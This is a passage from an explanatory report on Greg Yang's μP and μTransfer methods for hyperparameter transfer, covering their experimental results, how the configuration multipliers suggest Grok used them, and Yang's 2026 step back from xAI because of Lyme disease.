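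In practice, engineers replace $n$ in these rules with the ratio of the width to a chosen base width. At the base width, the model behaves exactly as it would under the standard parametrization, and the two diverge as the width grows. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) give the rules in this form in *u-μP* and note that most users pick a base width of 256 without much reason.

### From width 256 to width 4,096

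Suppose an engineer tunes a transformer of width 256 and finds that a learning rate of 0.006 works best. They want to train a model of width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. The table uses the multiplier form with a base width of 256. Its last column shows the obvious fix, which keeps the standard parametrization and divides every learning rate by 16.

| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, μP | Width 4,096, one lower rate |
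|---|---|---|---|
| Input learning rate | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.000375 |
| Hidden learning rate | 0.006 | 0.000375 | 0.000375 |
| Output learning rate | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.000375 |
| Output multiplier | 1 | 1/16 | 1 |

The engineer also lowers the standard deviation of the hidden weights' starting values from 1/16 to 1/64, as the $1/n$ variance rule requires. The output weights still start with a standard deviation of 1/16, but the multiplier reduces it to an effective 1/256.

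With these settings, one step changes a hidden unit's sum by about 1.5 in both the small model (256 × 0.006) and the large one (4,096 × 0.000375). The large model's output also changes by about 1.5 (4,096 × 0.006 ÷ 16). If the engineer had copied 0.006 to every layer and left out the multiplier, both changes in the large model would have been about 25.

The last column avoids that explosion, but its input layer learns at a sixteenth of the speed. In a language model the input weights are the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, and these were already learning at the right speed. Yang and colleagues found that after one Adam step under the standard parametrization, a transformer's output scores and attention scores had changed by more in wider models, while its word embeddings had changed by the same amount at every width. No single learning rate suits both, which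 probably explains why their standard transformer of width 8,192 did worse than the μP version even when they tuned its learning rate directly.

If the attention heads also grow, say from 64 to 128 dimensions, the divisor for attention scores goes from 8 to 16. Under the usual square-root rule, it would go to 11.3.

### Why the best settings should match

The argument that the best learning rate stays the same across widths comes from the infinite-width limit, since keeping the size of each step constant does not prove it by itself. If networks of different widths approach the same limit, the curve of final error against learning rate should approach a fixed curve, and the learning rate at its lowest point should settle.

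A sum of random numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose someone adds $n$ random numbers of typical size 1 and wants to multiply the total by a factor $c$ that gives it a typical size of 1. The best $c$ is 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.01 for 10,000, so the value tuned on the small sum is wrong for the large one. If they write $c$ as $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ and tune $\alpha$ instead, the best value is 1 for both sums. μP is meant to scale learning rates and starting weights in a similar way, so that values tuned on a small network also work on a large one. It has to scale all of them correctly at once, because if one is badly scaled, the others need larger and larger adjustments to compensate as the network grows.

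Yang and colleagues also argued that no other abc-parametrization would work. A fixed-kernel limit does not learn features, so a finite network that does can have quite different best settings. Some other parametrizations learn features but move certain layers less than they could. In the limit, those layers stay at their starting values, so their learning rates have no effect, although they matter in any finite network.

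These are good reasons, but not a proof. *Tensor Programs V* describes transfer across sufficiently large widths as theoretically guaranteed, but the first formal proof that the best learning rate converges came in Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), and it covers only linear networks.

μTransfer needs a width at which the best settings have stopped changing but the network's performance is still improving. If a small network already behaved just like a large one, there would be no reason to train the large one. Experiments show that such widths exist. Yang and colleagues suggested that the best settings converge quickly as width grows because they are a coarse property of the network, while the function it learns is a fine detail that converges slowly. They said they had no theoretical explanation, so the case for μTransfer in 2022 rested mostly on experimental results.

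### Tests on small models

The procedure is to write the large model in μP, tune a smaller version of it, and copy the settings to the large one. On the CIFAR-10 networks from the start of this section, the best learning rate at width 128 was now also the best at width 8,192. In another test, the team trained four-layer GPT-3-style transformers at widths from 256 to 32,768 with one set of hyperparameters. The wider models matched or beat the narrower ones at almost every point in training. The exception was a short stretch early on, which could be noise because the team had the resources for only one run per width.

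A translation task measured the method's savings more fairly. The target was a German-to-English transformer with 40 million parameters (learned numbers, mostly weights), and the small model was a quarter as wide, with 4 million. Yang and colleagues searched for settings on each model with the same amount of computing, enough to try five random combinations on the target or 64 on the small model. They repeated each search 25 times and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better).

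| BLEU score | 25th percentile | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the target directly | 33.62 | 35.00 | 35.45 |
| μTransfer from the small model | 35.27 | 35.33 | 35.53 |

The software's default settings, which its developers had presumably tuned carefully, scored 35.40. So μTransfer hardly raised the best achievable score and mainly made a poor result much less likely. Copying settings from the small model under the standard parametrization made training diverge. When both methods tried the same number of combinations of settings, instead of having the same budget, direct tuning did slightly better, but the gap vanished as the number grew. This makes sense if a narrow model is a noisy stand-in for a wide one.

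On a larger translation model with 211 million parameters, μTransfer scored 26.42, about the same as the default's 26.40, while direct tuning with three combinations scored 25.69 at best. The method also helped with image classification, where a network widened sixteenfold after tuning classified 95.29% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under μP, compared with 94.86% under the standard parametrization.

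### BERT-large

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It learns by predicting hidden words in a text, and it comes in a base version with 110 million parameters and a large version with 350 million. Yang and colleagues tuned both versions using one small model with 13 million parameters, a width of 256 and ten layers. The small model was shallower as well as narrower than both, so this experiment went beyond what the theory covers.

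They tried 256 random combinations of six hyperparameters: the main learning rate, a separate rate for the word embeddings, and four multipliers. Each trial ran for 100,000 steps, a tenth of a full run. They then trained the two full-size models with the best settings and compared them with models trained using the published settings for Megatron, Nvidia's version of BERT.

| | Test loss (lower is better) | MNLI accuracy, % | QQP accuracy, % |
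|---|---|---|---|
| Base, published settings | 1.995 | 84.2 / 84.2 | 90.6 |
| Base, μTransfer | 1.970 | 84.3 / 84.8 | 90.8 |
| Large, published settings | 1.731 | 86.3 / 86.2 | 90.9 |
| Large, μTransfer | 1.683 | 87.0 / 86.5 | 91.4 |

MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and its two figures are for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. QQP tests whether it can tell if two questions mean the same thing. μTransfer did better on every measure, and its lead was bigger on the large model than on the base one, except on MNLI's unfamiliar kinds of text. Copying the settings under the standard parametrization made both models diverge.

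According to the paper, the search used roughly as much compute as one full training run of BERT-large, and its figures support that. The small model trained 22 times as fast, and each trial was a tenth as long, so a trial took 1/220 of the compute of a full run and 256 trials took about 1.16 runs' worth. The same compute would have allowed one more attempt at training BERT-large directly.

Two details make the result a little less impressive. The team chose search ranges that included the settings already in use for BERT-large, so it started with some knowledge of what worked. It also picked the settings for fine-tuning, the short extra training on MNLI and QQP, by hand on the full-size models. Those fine-tuning settings cannot affect the test loss, which is measured before fine-tuning.

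### GPT-3

The experiment closest to xAI's later business used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of language models. The large model had 6.7 billion parameters, 32 blocks of layers and a width of 4,096. Reducing the width to 256 gave a small model with about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer.

OpenAI's engineers ran 467 trials on the small model with random combinations of six hyperparameters. They trained it on 4 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 350 of the trials and on 16 billion in the other 117, which confirmed that the same settings work best in short and longer trials. The learning rate and the scale of the starting weights mattered most. The team set the learning rate to 0.006 and left most of the other hyperparameters at their defaults.

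The cost of training a transformer is roughly proportional to its parameters times its training tokens. The full model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the search cost this fraction of the main run:

$$\frac{40\text{ million}\times(350\times 4\text{ billion}+117\times 16\text{ billion})}{6.7\text{ billion}\times 300\text{ billion}}\approx 0.065.$$

The paper rounds this to 7%. The formula overstates the compute used by counting the 101 trials that diverged as if they had run to the end, and understates it by leaving out failed attempts to train the full-size model.

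The first attempts often diverged because some numbers in the backward pass were too small for the engineers' 16-bit format and became zero. The engineers switched to a 32-bit format, which is slower, and the run finished. Yang and colleagues thought the cause might be that μTransfer had selected more aggressive settings than usual, such as a higher learning rate for some weights.

The table compares the result with a model that the team retrained using GPT-3's original settings, and with the published GPT-3 models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and LAMBADA tests whether it can supply a passage's last word.

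| | μTransfer, 6.7B | Retrained, 6.7B | Published, 6.7B | Published, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| HellaSwag, no examples in the prompt | 72.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5 | 70.8 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 |

Yang and colleagues described their model as comparable to the 13-billion-parameter model, which is fair given their full results. With no examples in the prompt, their model did better than the larger one on 21 of 32 tasks, worse on 10 and the same on one. With several examples, it did better on 15 and worse on 17.

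It is less clear how much of this is due to μTransfer. The new model used relative attention, which represents the distance between two words, while the published ones used absolute attention, which represents each word's position. The retrained model was supposed to remove that difference, but the team discovered after finishing that it had used absolute attention by mistake. It also trained in the 16-bit format and followed a different learning rate schedule. Any of these differences could account for some of the improvement. No one copied the small model's settings to the 6.7-billion-parameter model under the standard parametrization, so there is no direct comparison of the two ways of transferring settings at this scale.

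The BERT experiment is the better evidence that the method improves a model, but the GPT-3 experiment shows it working at a larger scale. Settings from a model 168 times smaller produced a good large model without anyone tuning the large one, and the search used a small part of the budget. This would interest a company like xAI, where one main run is too expensive to repeat.

### What transfers, and what was only tested

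Yang and colleagues divided hyperparameters into those they could copy from the small model to the large one, those they could not, and those that define the scale of training and may differ between the two models.

| Can be copied | Cannot be copied reliably | May differ between small and large |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and its schedule | Dropout | Width |
| Momentum and Adam's averaging settings | Weight decay | Depth |
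| Size of the starting weights | Other settings that mainly limit overfitting | Batch size, sequence length, training time |
| Multipliers | | |

Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay pulls weights toward zero. Both are meant to stop a network from memorizing its data, so the right amount of each depends on how much data there is, which μP doesn't account for. For the same reason, Yang and his coauthors did not expect the method to be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets. They also warned that settings might not carry over to different data or a different task.

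Width is the only dimension in the last column supported by theory. For the others, the team had only experiments on transformers, within limited ranges. It recommended that the small model have a width of at least 256, four layers, batches of 32 examples, sequences of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. Transfer worked least well across depth. The best size for the starting weights did not transfer well between depths, and nothing transferred reliably across depth in transformers that normalize their values after each block instead of before it. Even across width, the best settings drifted slightly, though usually with little effect on the error.

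Later researchers found more conditions for transfer to work. Blake and colleagues found that it broke down in a more typical language-model setup until they changed the normalization and the weight decay. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent findings that the method helps mainly early in training unless weight decay is adjusted. Others have extended μP to other architectures and optimizers.

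Tensor Programs V also recommends starting the output weights at zero, because a narrow network's random initial output is large enough to send its training in a different direction from a wide network's. Attention heads in the small model should not get too small, or the hyperparameter search becomes very noisy. The paper warns that μP is easy to implement wrongly and recommends checking for errors by training models of several widths for just a few steps and seeing whether the values in any layer grow or shrink with width.

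They also used the method in reverse. When a transformer of width 8,192 kept diverging, they converted its settings to a model of width 256, reproduced the failure there, and traced it to exploding attention scores. They did something similar for a language model with 6 billion parameters, fixing the problem by retuning a copy with 100 million. Diagnosing a failure this way takes more judgment than copying a learning rate, and it is a more plausible example of what an expert adds once the rules are public.

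By March 2022 anyone could download the rules, the advice and the code. Microsoft listed what was still missing: a theory of depth, a way to handle fine-tuning, and rules for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The mixture-of-experts rules would matter at xAI, because the first Grok model was of that type.

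## 2023 to 2025: Yang's work at xAI and the signs of it in Grok

At xAI, Yang worked on only one of the gaps that Microsoft listed in 2022, depth. His stated ambitions were much broader. When the company launched in July 2023, he tweeted that it would develop a mathematical "theory of everything" for large neural networks, and that the resulting AI would let everyone understand "our mathematical universe" in new ways. *A Small Step Toward a Big Goal* (Knight, 2023), a newsletter by the journalist Will Knight, includes the tweet but misprints Yang's name as Greg Wang.

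The tweet mentions two projects: using mathematics to understand AI, and using AI to do mathematics. Yang called them "Math for AI" and "AI for Math", according to LongPort's *Musk xAI's first research findings are released* (2023), a translated article from the Chinese outlet Quantum Bit. Only the first continued his earlier research. On his web page, he gave Math for AI two aims, scaling and safety. His two main papers from this period are about scaling.

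He had outlined the scaling part two days before the launch, in a talk abstract that still listed his employer as Microsoft Research. The abstract, *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics in large scale deep learning* (Yang, 2023), proposed an "Optimal Scaling Thesis" that connects infinite-size limits with optimal design. μP was one instance, with width as the measure of size, and the thesis was meant to cover other measures too.

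Musk described the mission more loosely. At a public discussion on 14 July, where Yang also spoke, he suggested that xAI's mission statement could be "What the hell is really going on?" (Fortune, 2023). Knight found the company's goals a little odd, because much of the recent progress in AI had come from making existing systems bigger, and suspected that the grand language was mainly meant to attract researchers. That may well be right, but Yang's part of the plan was more practical than the slogan, because his theory was largely about how to make existing systems bigger.

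### Scaling with depth

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, looked for a version of μP that would let people tune a shallow network and copy the settings to a deep one. They studied residual networks, in which each **block** of layers adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Transformers work this way too. If $x^{l-1}$ is the vector that enters block $l$ and $g^l$ is the block's calculation, the usual rule is $x^l = x^{l-1} + g^l(x^{l-1})$. For a network with $L$ blocks, the paper changes it to

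$$x^l = x^{l-1} + \frac{a}{\sqrt{L}}\,g^l(x^{l-1}),$$

where $a$ is a constant to tune. It also divides the Adam learning rate for the weights in the blocks by $\sqrt{L}$. Plain gradient descent needs no such division, because the multiplier already makes the gradients smaller by the same factor. Yang and his co-authors named this rule Depth-μP.

A simple case shows why depth needs a multiplier at all. Suppose each block multiplies its input by a random matrix that preserves the input's typical size. Adding the result to the input then doubles the average square, and after 64 blocks, the depth of the first two Grok models, it has grown by a factor of $2^{64}$. With a multiplier of 1/8, each block adds only 1/64 to the average square, which ends up 2.7 times as large as it started. The figure is also 2.7 for 1,024 blocks with a multiplier of 1/32. (Transformers normalize the input to each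 block, which slows the growth a lot but does not stop it.)

The learning rate also has to shrink. The table lists typical sizes, scaled so that a block without a multiplier outputs values of size 1 and one step at the original learning rate changes those values by 1.

| | 64 blocks | 1,024 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, and factor on the learning rate | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| What each block adds before training | 1/8 | 1/32 |
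| Total before training | 1 | 1 |
| Change in each block's contribution after one step | 1/64 | 1/1,024 |
| Total change | 1 | 1 |

Before training, the contributions are random and partly cancel, so 64 of them add up to only eight times the size of one. The changes from a training step mostly point in the same direction, so 64 of them add up to 64 times the size of one. μP deals with the same difference between starting weights and updates across width, and here it recurs across depth. With the multiplier but an unchanged learning rate, the total change would be 8 in the shallower network and 32 in the deeper one.

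Other combinations also give stable training. For example, dividing each block's output by $L$ instead of $\sqrt{L}$ and keeping the Adam learning rate constant also lets one step change the total by about 1. But the random contributions before training then add up to only $1/\sqrt{L}$, which vanishes as the network gets deeper. Neighbouring layers end up computing nearly the same thing, which wastes many of the network's parameters. Yang and colleagues measured this with **feature diversity**, the difference between the outputs of nearby layers. For two layers separated by 1% of the network's depth, the difference is roughly 0.1 under Depth-μP and 0.01 under the $1/L$ rule, leaving out constant factors.

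They considered every combination of a multiplier $L^{-\alpha}$ and an update size $L^{-\gamma}$. Training is stable and achieves something only if $\alpha + \gamma = 1$ and $\alpha$ is at least 1/2. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1/2 but no more than 1, neighbouring layers become redundant, and if it is greater than 1, the values inside the network explode during training. That leaves $\alpha = \gamma = 1/2$. They proved their claims for linear networks and gave heuristic arguments for nonlinear ones. They let the width go to infinity before the depth, so the results apply to networks that are much wider than they are deep, as most large language models are.

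The $1/L$ rule has an infinite-depth limit in which the network learns features, but the best learning rate still drifted with depth when the team tested it. So a limit, even one with feature learning, does not guarantee that settings transfer. Yang and his co-authors called the belief that it does a popular misconception. They argued that the best settings transfer only under the parametrization with the best limit, and that finding it requires classifying all the possible limits first. This is a more careful version of the argument for μTransfer across width, and it explains why Yang spent so much effort on classifications.

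To test Depth-μP, the team trained residual networks of width 256 on CIFAR-10, with 8 to 1,024 single-layer blocks. From 64 blocks on, the best learning rate stayed at about 0.001, and deeper networks consistently reached a lower training error. Without scaling for depth, the best learning rate shifted a lot, and the very deep networks did worse even at their own best rates. The idea of feature diversity also led the team to suggest units that output the absolute value of their sum instead of replacing negative sums with zero. These units make the gradients in neighbouring blocks less alike, and they improved training considerably in these networks.

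### Blocks with two layers

Like every other transformer, Grok has blocks with more than one layer. A transformer layer consists of an attention block and a second block that processes each position separately, and Yang and colleagues counted each block as two layers deep. They found that no rule of this kind works properly for such blocks.

The trouble comes from how two layers learn together. Suppose training changes each of a block's two matrices by a fraction $\delta$ of its starting size. In the simplest case, the block's output changes by a factor of

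$$(1+\delta)^2 = 1 + 2\delta + \delta^2.$$

The $2\delta$ comes from the matrices changing separately, and the $\delta^2$ comes from them changing together. Depth-μP makes $\delta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$. With 4 blocks and $\delta = 1/2$, the joint part is a quarter as large as the separate part. With 1,024 blocks and $\delta = 1/32$, it is 1/64 as large, and in the limit of infinite depth it disappears. Each matrix then learns as if the other one in its block had not changed. The network as a whole still learns features, but there is no feature learning inside each block. Larger updates would restore the joint part, but they would make training unstable or neighbouring layers redundant.

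In the experiments, doubling the learning rate in a network with two blocks had about the same effect as quadrupling the multiplier, because the two layers' changes multiplied. In a network with 1,024 blocks, it had the same effect as only doubling the multiplier. A rule for scaling the learning rate and the multiplier can shift the best combination of the two, but it cannot change how large a change in one matches a given change in the other. With the same number of parameters, networks with two-layer blocks also did worse than networks with one-layer blocks, though longer training sometimes closed the gap.

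The team then trained transformers of different depths on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, for 3,900 steps and about 4 billion tokens each. At the end of training, the best learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$, as the rule requires, but halfway through it had been about the same at every depth. The deeper models also started out worse than the shallower ones and overtook them only later. Yang and colleagues concluded that the rule might be useful for transformers but would probably be brittle, and could fail if the architecture or just the length of training changed. They thought it could be more robust to measure how the best learning rate changes with model size and extend the trend, as developers of large models already did.

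The main theoretical paper Yang wrote at xAI ended by recommending careful trial and error for the architecture the company was using. According to LongPort, he said in a live broadcast about the paper that the results were research not yet directly related to practical applications. The paper left open which extra hyperparameters a transformer would need for reliable transfer across depth. Other researchers have since proposed their own rules, and work on the theory has continued in papers such as *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025).

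### One rule for every weight matrix

The other paper, *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023), is easier to use. It replaced μP's separate rules for input, hidden and output weights with a single rule about how much a matrix can stretch a vector.

The **spectral norm** of a matrix, written $\|W\|_*$, is the largest factor by which it can increase a vector's length. A vector with $n$ entries of size 1 has length $\sqrt{n}$. If a layer receives $n_\text{in}$ values of size 1 and should pass on $n_\text{out}$ values of size 1, it has to turn a vector of length $\sqrt{n_\text{in}}$ into one of length $\sqrt{n_\text{out}}$. For features to change by a similar amount in training, the update $\Delta W$ has to do the same. The condition is therefore

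$$\|W\|_* \;\text{and}\; \|\Delta W\|_* \;\text{both proportional to}\; \sqrt{\frac{n_\text{out}}{n_\text{in}}}.$$

The argument works only if the vectors that reach a layer point in the directions that its matrix stretches most. For updates, this follows almost directly from how they are computed. The update from a single training example is a product of two vectors, one of which is the layer's input, so it stretches that input as much as it can stretch any vector of the same length. Updates from many examples at once don't have this exact form, but the paper reports that they keep most of this structure. In a layer with 300 units, the effective number of independent directions in an update stayed below 10 even for large batches.

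The rent network from earlier has two inputs, one output and two hidden layers of width 4,096. The table shows what the condition requires of each matrix, leaving out constant factors.

| | Required stretch | Size of starting weights | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 45 | 1 | $\eta$ |
| Hidden weights | 1 | 1/64 | $\eta$/4,096 |
| Output weights | 1/64 | 1/4,096 | $\eta$/4,096 |

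The last two columns are the basic μP rules from 2022. For the hidden weights, a random matrix with entries of size 1/64 stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 2, which is close enough to 1. One Adam step moves every entry by the same amount $c$, in a pattern that can stretch a vector by a factor of 4,096$c$, so $c$ has to be about 1/4,096. Yang had needed infinite-width limits to get these numbers, but here they take a few lines of linear algebra. Yang and his coauthors also proved, with Tensor Programs, that μP is the only stable abc-parametrization that satisfies the condition.

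The hidden row also shows that how much the weights move in training depends on whether one measures them individually or by the spectral norm. Theorists often remarked that the weights of very wide networks barely move, and individually they barely do in this example. A step changes each hidden weight by only 1/4,096, compared with a starting value of 1/64. Yet the step affects the layer's output about as much as the starting weights do, because the small changes are coordinated and the starting weights are not.

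To check the theory, Yang and colleagues trained three-layer networks of widths from 16 to 4,096 on 200 images of aeroplanes and cars. Under μP, the relative change in the hidden features over training was about the same at every width. Under the tangent kernel's scaling, it fell in proportion to one over the square root of the width, as predicted. The theory strictly covers only a number of steps that is small compared with the width, but these networks trained for 10,000 steps, more than the width in every case. The researchers were surprised at how well the predictions held. This is some evidence against the worry that real networks drift away from their infinite-width limit during long training, though 200 images is a very small test.

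The paper credits Yang with the central insight about the spectral norm and with the Tensor Programs proofs. James Simon led the writing, and Jeremy Bernstein had developed an early form of the idea. In both this paper and *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang was the only author who gave xAI as his affiliation. His collaborators were at universities and other companies.

Yang also wanted outsiders to understand the work. The spectral paper has no number in the Tensor Programs series because the series was known for being hard to read. Yang joked on his web page that people would be more likely to read the paper without one, and he recommended starting with it. After October 2023, an engineer could apply μP without learning most of the theory behind it, which made Yang's papers more useful to xAI's competitors and his own knowledge of them a little less rare.

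### What Yang said about Grok

Yang himself made the clearest statement that xAI used his method. In the abstract for *The unreasonable effectiveness of (nonlinear) random matrix theory in artificial intelligence*, a talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto on 13 November 2023, he called hyperparameter transfer "a critical component of frontier artificial intelligence systems, including xAI's Grok" (Yang, 2023).

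The timing fits, since xAI had finished pretraining Grok-1 the month before, according to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1*. As a founder and the method's main inventor, Yang was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to call his own invention critical. The abstract gives no details of which settings xAI transferred, from what size of model, or how much this saved. It also doesn't establish that Yang did the work, since Igor Babuschkin, another founder, had co-authored the μTransfer paper and could also have set it up.

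xAI was probably not the first company to use μTransfer on a leading model. Yang wrote of "systems" in the plural, and LongPort reports that he had acknowledged that OpenAI used the method for GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four months before xAI's launch. If the report is right, μTransfer helped xAI do something that its main rival could already do.

### The multipliers in Grok-1 and Grok-2

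There is also physical evidence of a sort, because nobody can run a model properly without its output multiplier. xAI made Grok-1's weights public on 17 March 2024, as CAAI's *Grok-1 Weights Released*, a University of Kentucky page, records, and it later released those of Grok-2. The configurations for the two models include these numbers:

| | Grok-1 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width $n$ | 6,144 | 8,192 |
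| Output multiplier | 0.5774 | 0.5 |
| $\sqrt{2{,}048/n}$ | 0.5774 | 0.5 |
| Embedding multiplier | 78.38 | 90.51 |
| $\sqrt{n}$ | 78.38 | 90.51 |
| Output multiplier ÷ embedding multiplier | 0.00737 | 0.00552 |

The values come from sources outside xAI. The Grok-1 column is from a third-party port on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Grok-2 column is from a copy of that model's configuration, also on Hugging Face. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has the same multipliers for Grok-1. xAI's release post for Grok-1 gives the model's size (314 billion parameters, a quarter of them active for any token) but no multipliers. xAI's *Grok 2*, the official download page, describes a model "trained and used at xAI in 2024" and doesn't list them either. Users would probably notice a serious mistake in the output multiplier, because it would make a model's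 next-word predictions far too certain or too uncertain, but the ports may have copied from one another.

The output multipliers look wrong when compared directly with the μP tables. In the multiplier form, the output multiplier is proportional to $1/n$, so increasing the width from 6,144 to 8,192 should reduce it by 25%. It fell by 13%, which matches $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The mismatch disappears once the embedding multiplier is included. In the Grok-1 port, the same matrix embeds input words and scores possible next words. The multiplier form of μP uses 1 for the input and $1/n$ for the output. Under Adam, both can be multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$ if the starting values and learning rate shrink to match. This gives $\sqrt{n}$ for the input and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the output, which matches Grok up to a constant factor. Because the two multipliers share a matrix, this kind of rescaling can't change the ratio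 between them. Under μP, the ratio of output to input multiplier should be proportional to $1/n$, and it falls by exactly 25% between Grok-1 and Grok-2.

The fit is good, but it rests on only two models, and a curve of the form "constant times a power of the width" can pass through any two points. This one is more convincing because the power is exactly −1/2 and the constant involves a round number, 2,048. The port also gives Grok-1's output multiplier to sixteen digits, so someone almost certainly calculated it from a formula instead of tuning it by hand. However, the formula might not use width. Both models have one attention head for every 128 units of width, so a rule based on the number of heads would give the same values.

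The embedding multiplier alone is weak evidence of Yang's influence, because the original 2017 transformer also multiplied its embeddings by the square root of the width, as do Google's Gemma models. The output multiplier is stronger evidence because the original transformer did not have one. With a shared matrix, a $\sqrt{n}$ embedding multiplier and no output multiplier, the ratio would have fallen by only 13%.

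The configurations don't give the size of the starting weights or the learning rate for each layer, which would help to show whether Grok followed μP here. It did if the shared matrix started with entries of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ and its learning rate also shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the entries started at a constant size instead, a $1/\sqrt{n}$ output multiplier would just be the ordinary scaling in another form. That is less likely because the embedding multiplier would then make the network's input grow with its width, which is normally undesirable. It is also unclear whether Grok-2 uses a shared matrix. A modified copy of its configuration on Hugging Face lists the two matrices as separate. If they were separate in training, each could be rescaled independently, and the argument from the ratio would no longer apply to Grok-2.

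If xAI did use μP, 2,048 may be the base width, because the output multiplier equals 1 at that width. It is perhaps also the width of the small model on which xAI tuned its settings. Both are guesses, and a base width can be just a convention.

Other traces of Yang's theory are missing or impossible to detect. vLLM divides Grok's attention scores by the square root of the head size, where μP would divide by the head size. But the heads have 128 dimensions in both models, so the two rules can't be told apart here. The code also lacks the $1/\sqrt{L}$ multiplier that Depth-μP would require on each block. Both models have 64 layers, so their depths can't be compared, and each block's output passes through a normalization step with learned scales that could hide a constant factor. The simplest explanation is that xAI didn't use the depth rule, which would be consistent with the doubts about transformers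 in the Depth-μP paper.

Taken with the 2023 abstract, the multipliers make it likely that xAI used some form of μP for Grok-1 and fairly likely that it did for Grok-2. They give no evidence about Grok 4 or about how much Yang was still involved in training by 2025.

### The rest of his job

On his web page, Yang called himself a mathematician at xAI. Coverage of his departure described his work as "deep learning theory and mathematical modeling". The reporter's description fits the two papers reasonably well, but it is not a job title or evidence of what he did from day to day.

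On 20 January 2026, the day Yang announced he was stepping down, X published the code that chooses posts for its users' main feed. PPC Land (2026), which attributes the announcement to X's engineering team, reports that the system uses a transformer adapted from Grok-1 to predict 15 kinds of reaction to a post, such as a reply, a repost or a block. Yang's influence on Grok-1 may have reached the feed through this transformer. The shared date is not evidence of a closer connection, since Musk had promised on 10 January to publish the code within a week.

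## January 2026: the resignation, the illness and the adviser role

Yang announced his illness in a post on X on Tuesday 20 January. Business Insider's *xAI cofounder is taking a step back* reports that he fell ill in early 2025 and thought he had recovered, but weeks later was still tired and less creative than before. His symptoms got worse over time. Workouts or certain foods could exhaust him for days, and one week he slept twelve hours a day without recovering.

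After several rounds of tests, his doctor diagnosed Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that people usually catch from ticks. The diagnosis surprised Yang, who did not remember a tick bite. He thought he had probably caught the disease long ago, and wrote that the symptoms weren't noticeable "until I pushed myself hard building xAI and weakened my immune system".

He wrote that he was moving to an informal advisory role immediately to "go founder mode on my health". Founder mode is Silicon Valley slang for running every part of a company closely instead of leaving it to managers. He felt lucky to have caught the disease relatively early and planned to push himself even harder once he recovered.

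Musk replied that he hoped Yang would get well soon and added, "Maybe Grok will find a cure!" He was presumably joking, but he did have medical ambitions for Grok. In 2024 he had asked X users to upload their medical data to it. Fortune (2026) revisited that request nine days before Yang's post. In that article, Matthew McCoy, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, said he would not feel comfortable contributing his own data.

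According to Yang's LinkedIn profile, which Business Insider cites, he joined xAI in June 2023, so he spent about two years and seven months there. By the account in his post, he was unwell for roughly the last third of that time, which includes the release of Grok 4 in July 2025. If his work suffered, xAI had begun to lose some of his expertise well before January 2026, and comparing its models before and after that date would understate the effect of losing it. But lower energy doesn't necessarily mean lower output, and how much he worked in 2025 is not public.

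### What an informal adviser does

Journalists described the move in different ways. Bloomberg Law used "Leaves" in its headline and "stepping down" in its first sentence, but also reported that Yang would stay on as an adviser. Business Insider wrote that he was "stepping back". Three weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that half of xAI's founding team, including Yang, had left. "Resignation" is a reasonable word for giving up a full-time job, but it does not appear in the passages that Business Insider and Bloomberg Law quoted from Yang's post. It also suggests a more complete departure than the one he described.

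"Informal adviser" can mean a weekly call or an occasional text message, with or without pay. Business Insider's account gives no hours, pay, subjects or end date, and neither Yang nor xAI seems to have published any terms. It is therefore unclear from the title how much Yang continued to contribute to xAI, if at all.

Fidji Simo's role at OpenAI shows how close such an arrangement can be. Simo ran the part of the company that turns its research into products until July 2026, when she left that job because of a chronic illness and stayed on as an adviser. She told Fortune (2026) that she was still in a Slack channel with the leadership team and regularly spoke there with Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, who had taken over most of her responsibilities. Yang may have had similar access, or he may have had little further contact with xAI.

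Yang's expertise would be much more useful to xAI if he could still see its code and training records. Without that access, he could explain the theory but would have trouble finding a mistake in how xAI had applied it to a particular model. In a short call, he could suggest reproducing a training failure in a small copy of the model, as he and his colleagues had done in 2022. But someone at xAI would first have to notice the problem and think of asking him, and then run the tests. Even if he advised fairly actively, xAI would probably lose more of his day-to-day attention to training than of his help with specific questions.

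### How doctors diagnose Lyme disease

Lyme disease typically begins with fever, headache, muscle aches and fatigue, often with a bull's-eye rash around the bite, according to Stanford Report (2025). Without treatment, the infection can spread and cause mainly joint pain, but sometimes fatigue, a stiff neck or heart palpitations. Many patients do not remember a bite, partly because young ticks are about the size of a poppy seed.

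A doctor can diagnose Lyme disease from the rash alone if the patient has been somewhere with infected ticks. In other cases, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends two blood tests, the second only if the first is positive or unclear. The standard tests look for antibodies, which the immune system makes in response to the bacterium, not the bacterium itself. Antibodies take several weeks to appear, so a test soon after the bite can miss a real infection. They can also stay in the blood for years after the infection has gone, so a positive result does not prove that the patient is still infected or that Lyme disease explains their symptoms.

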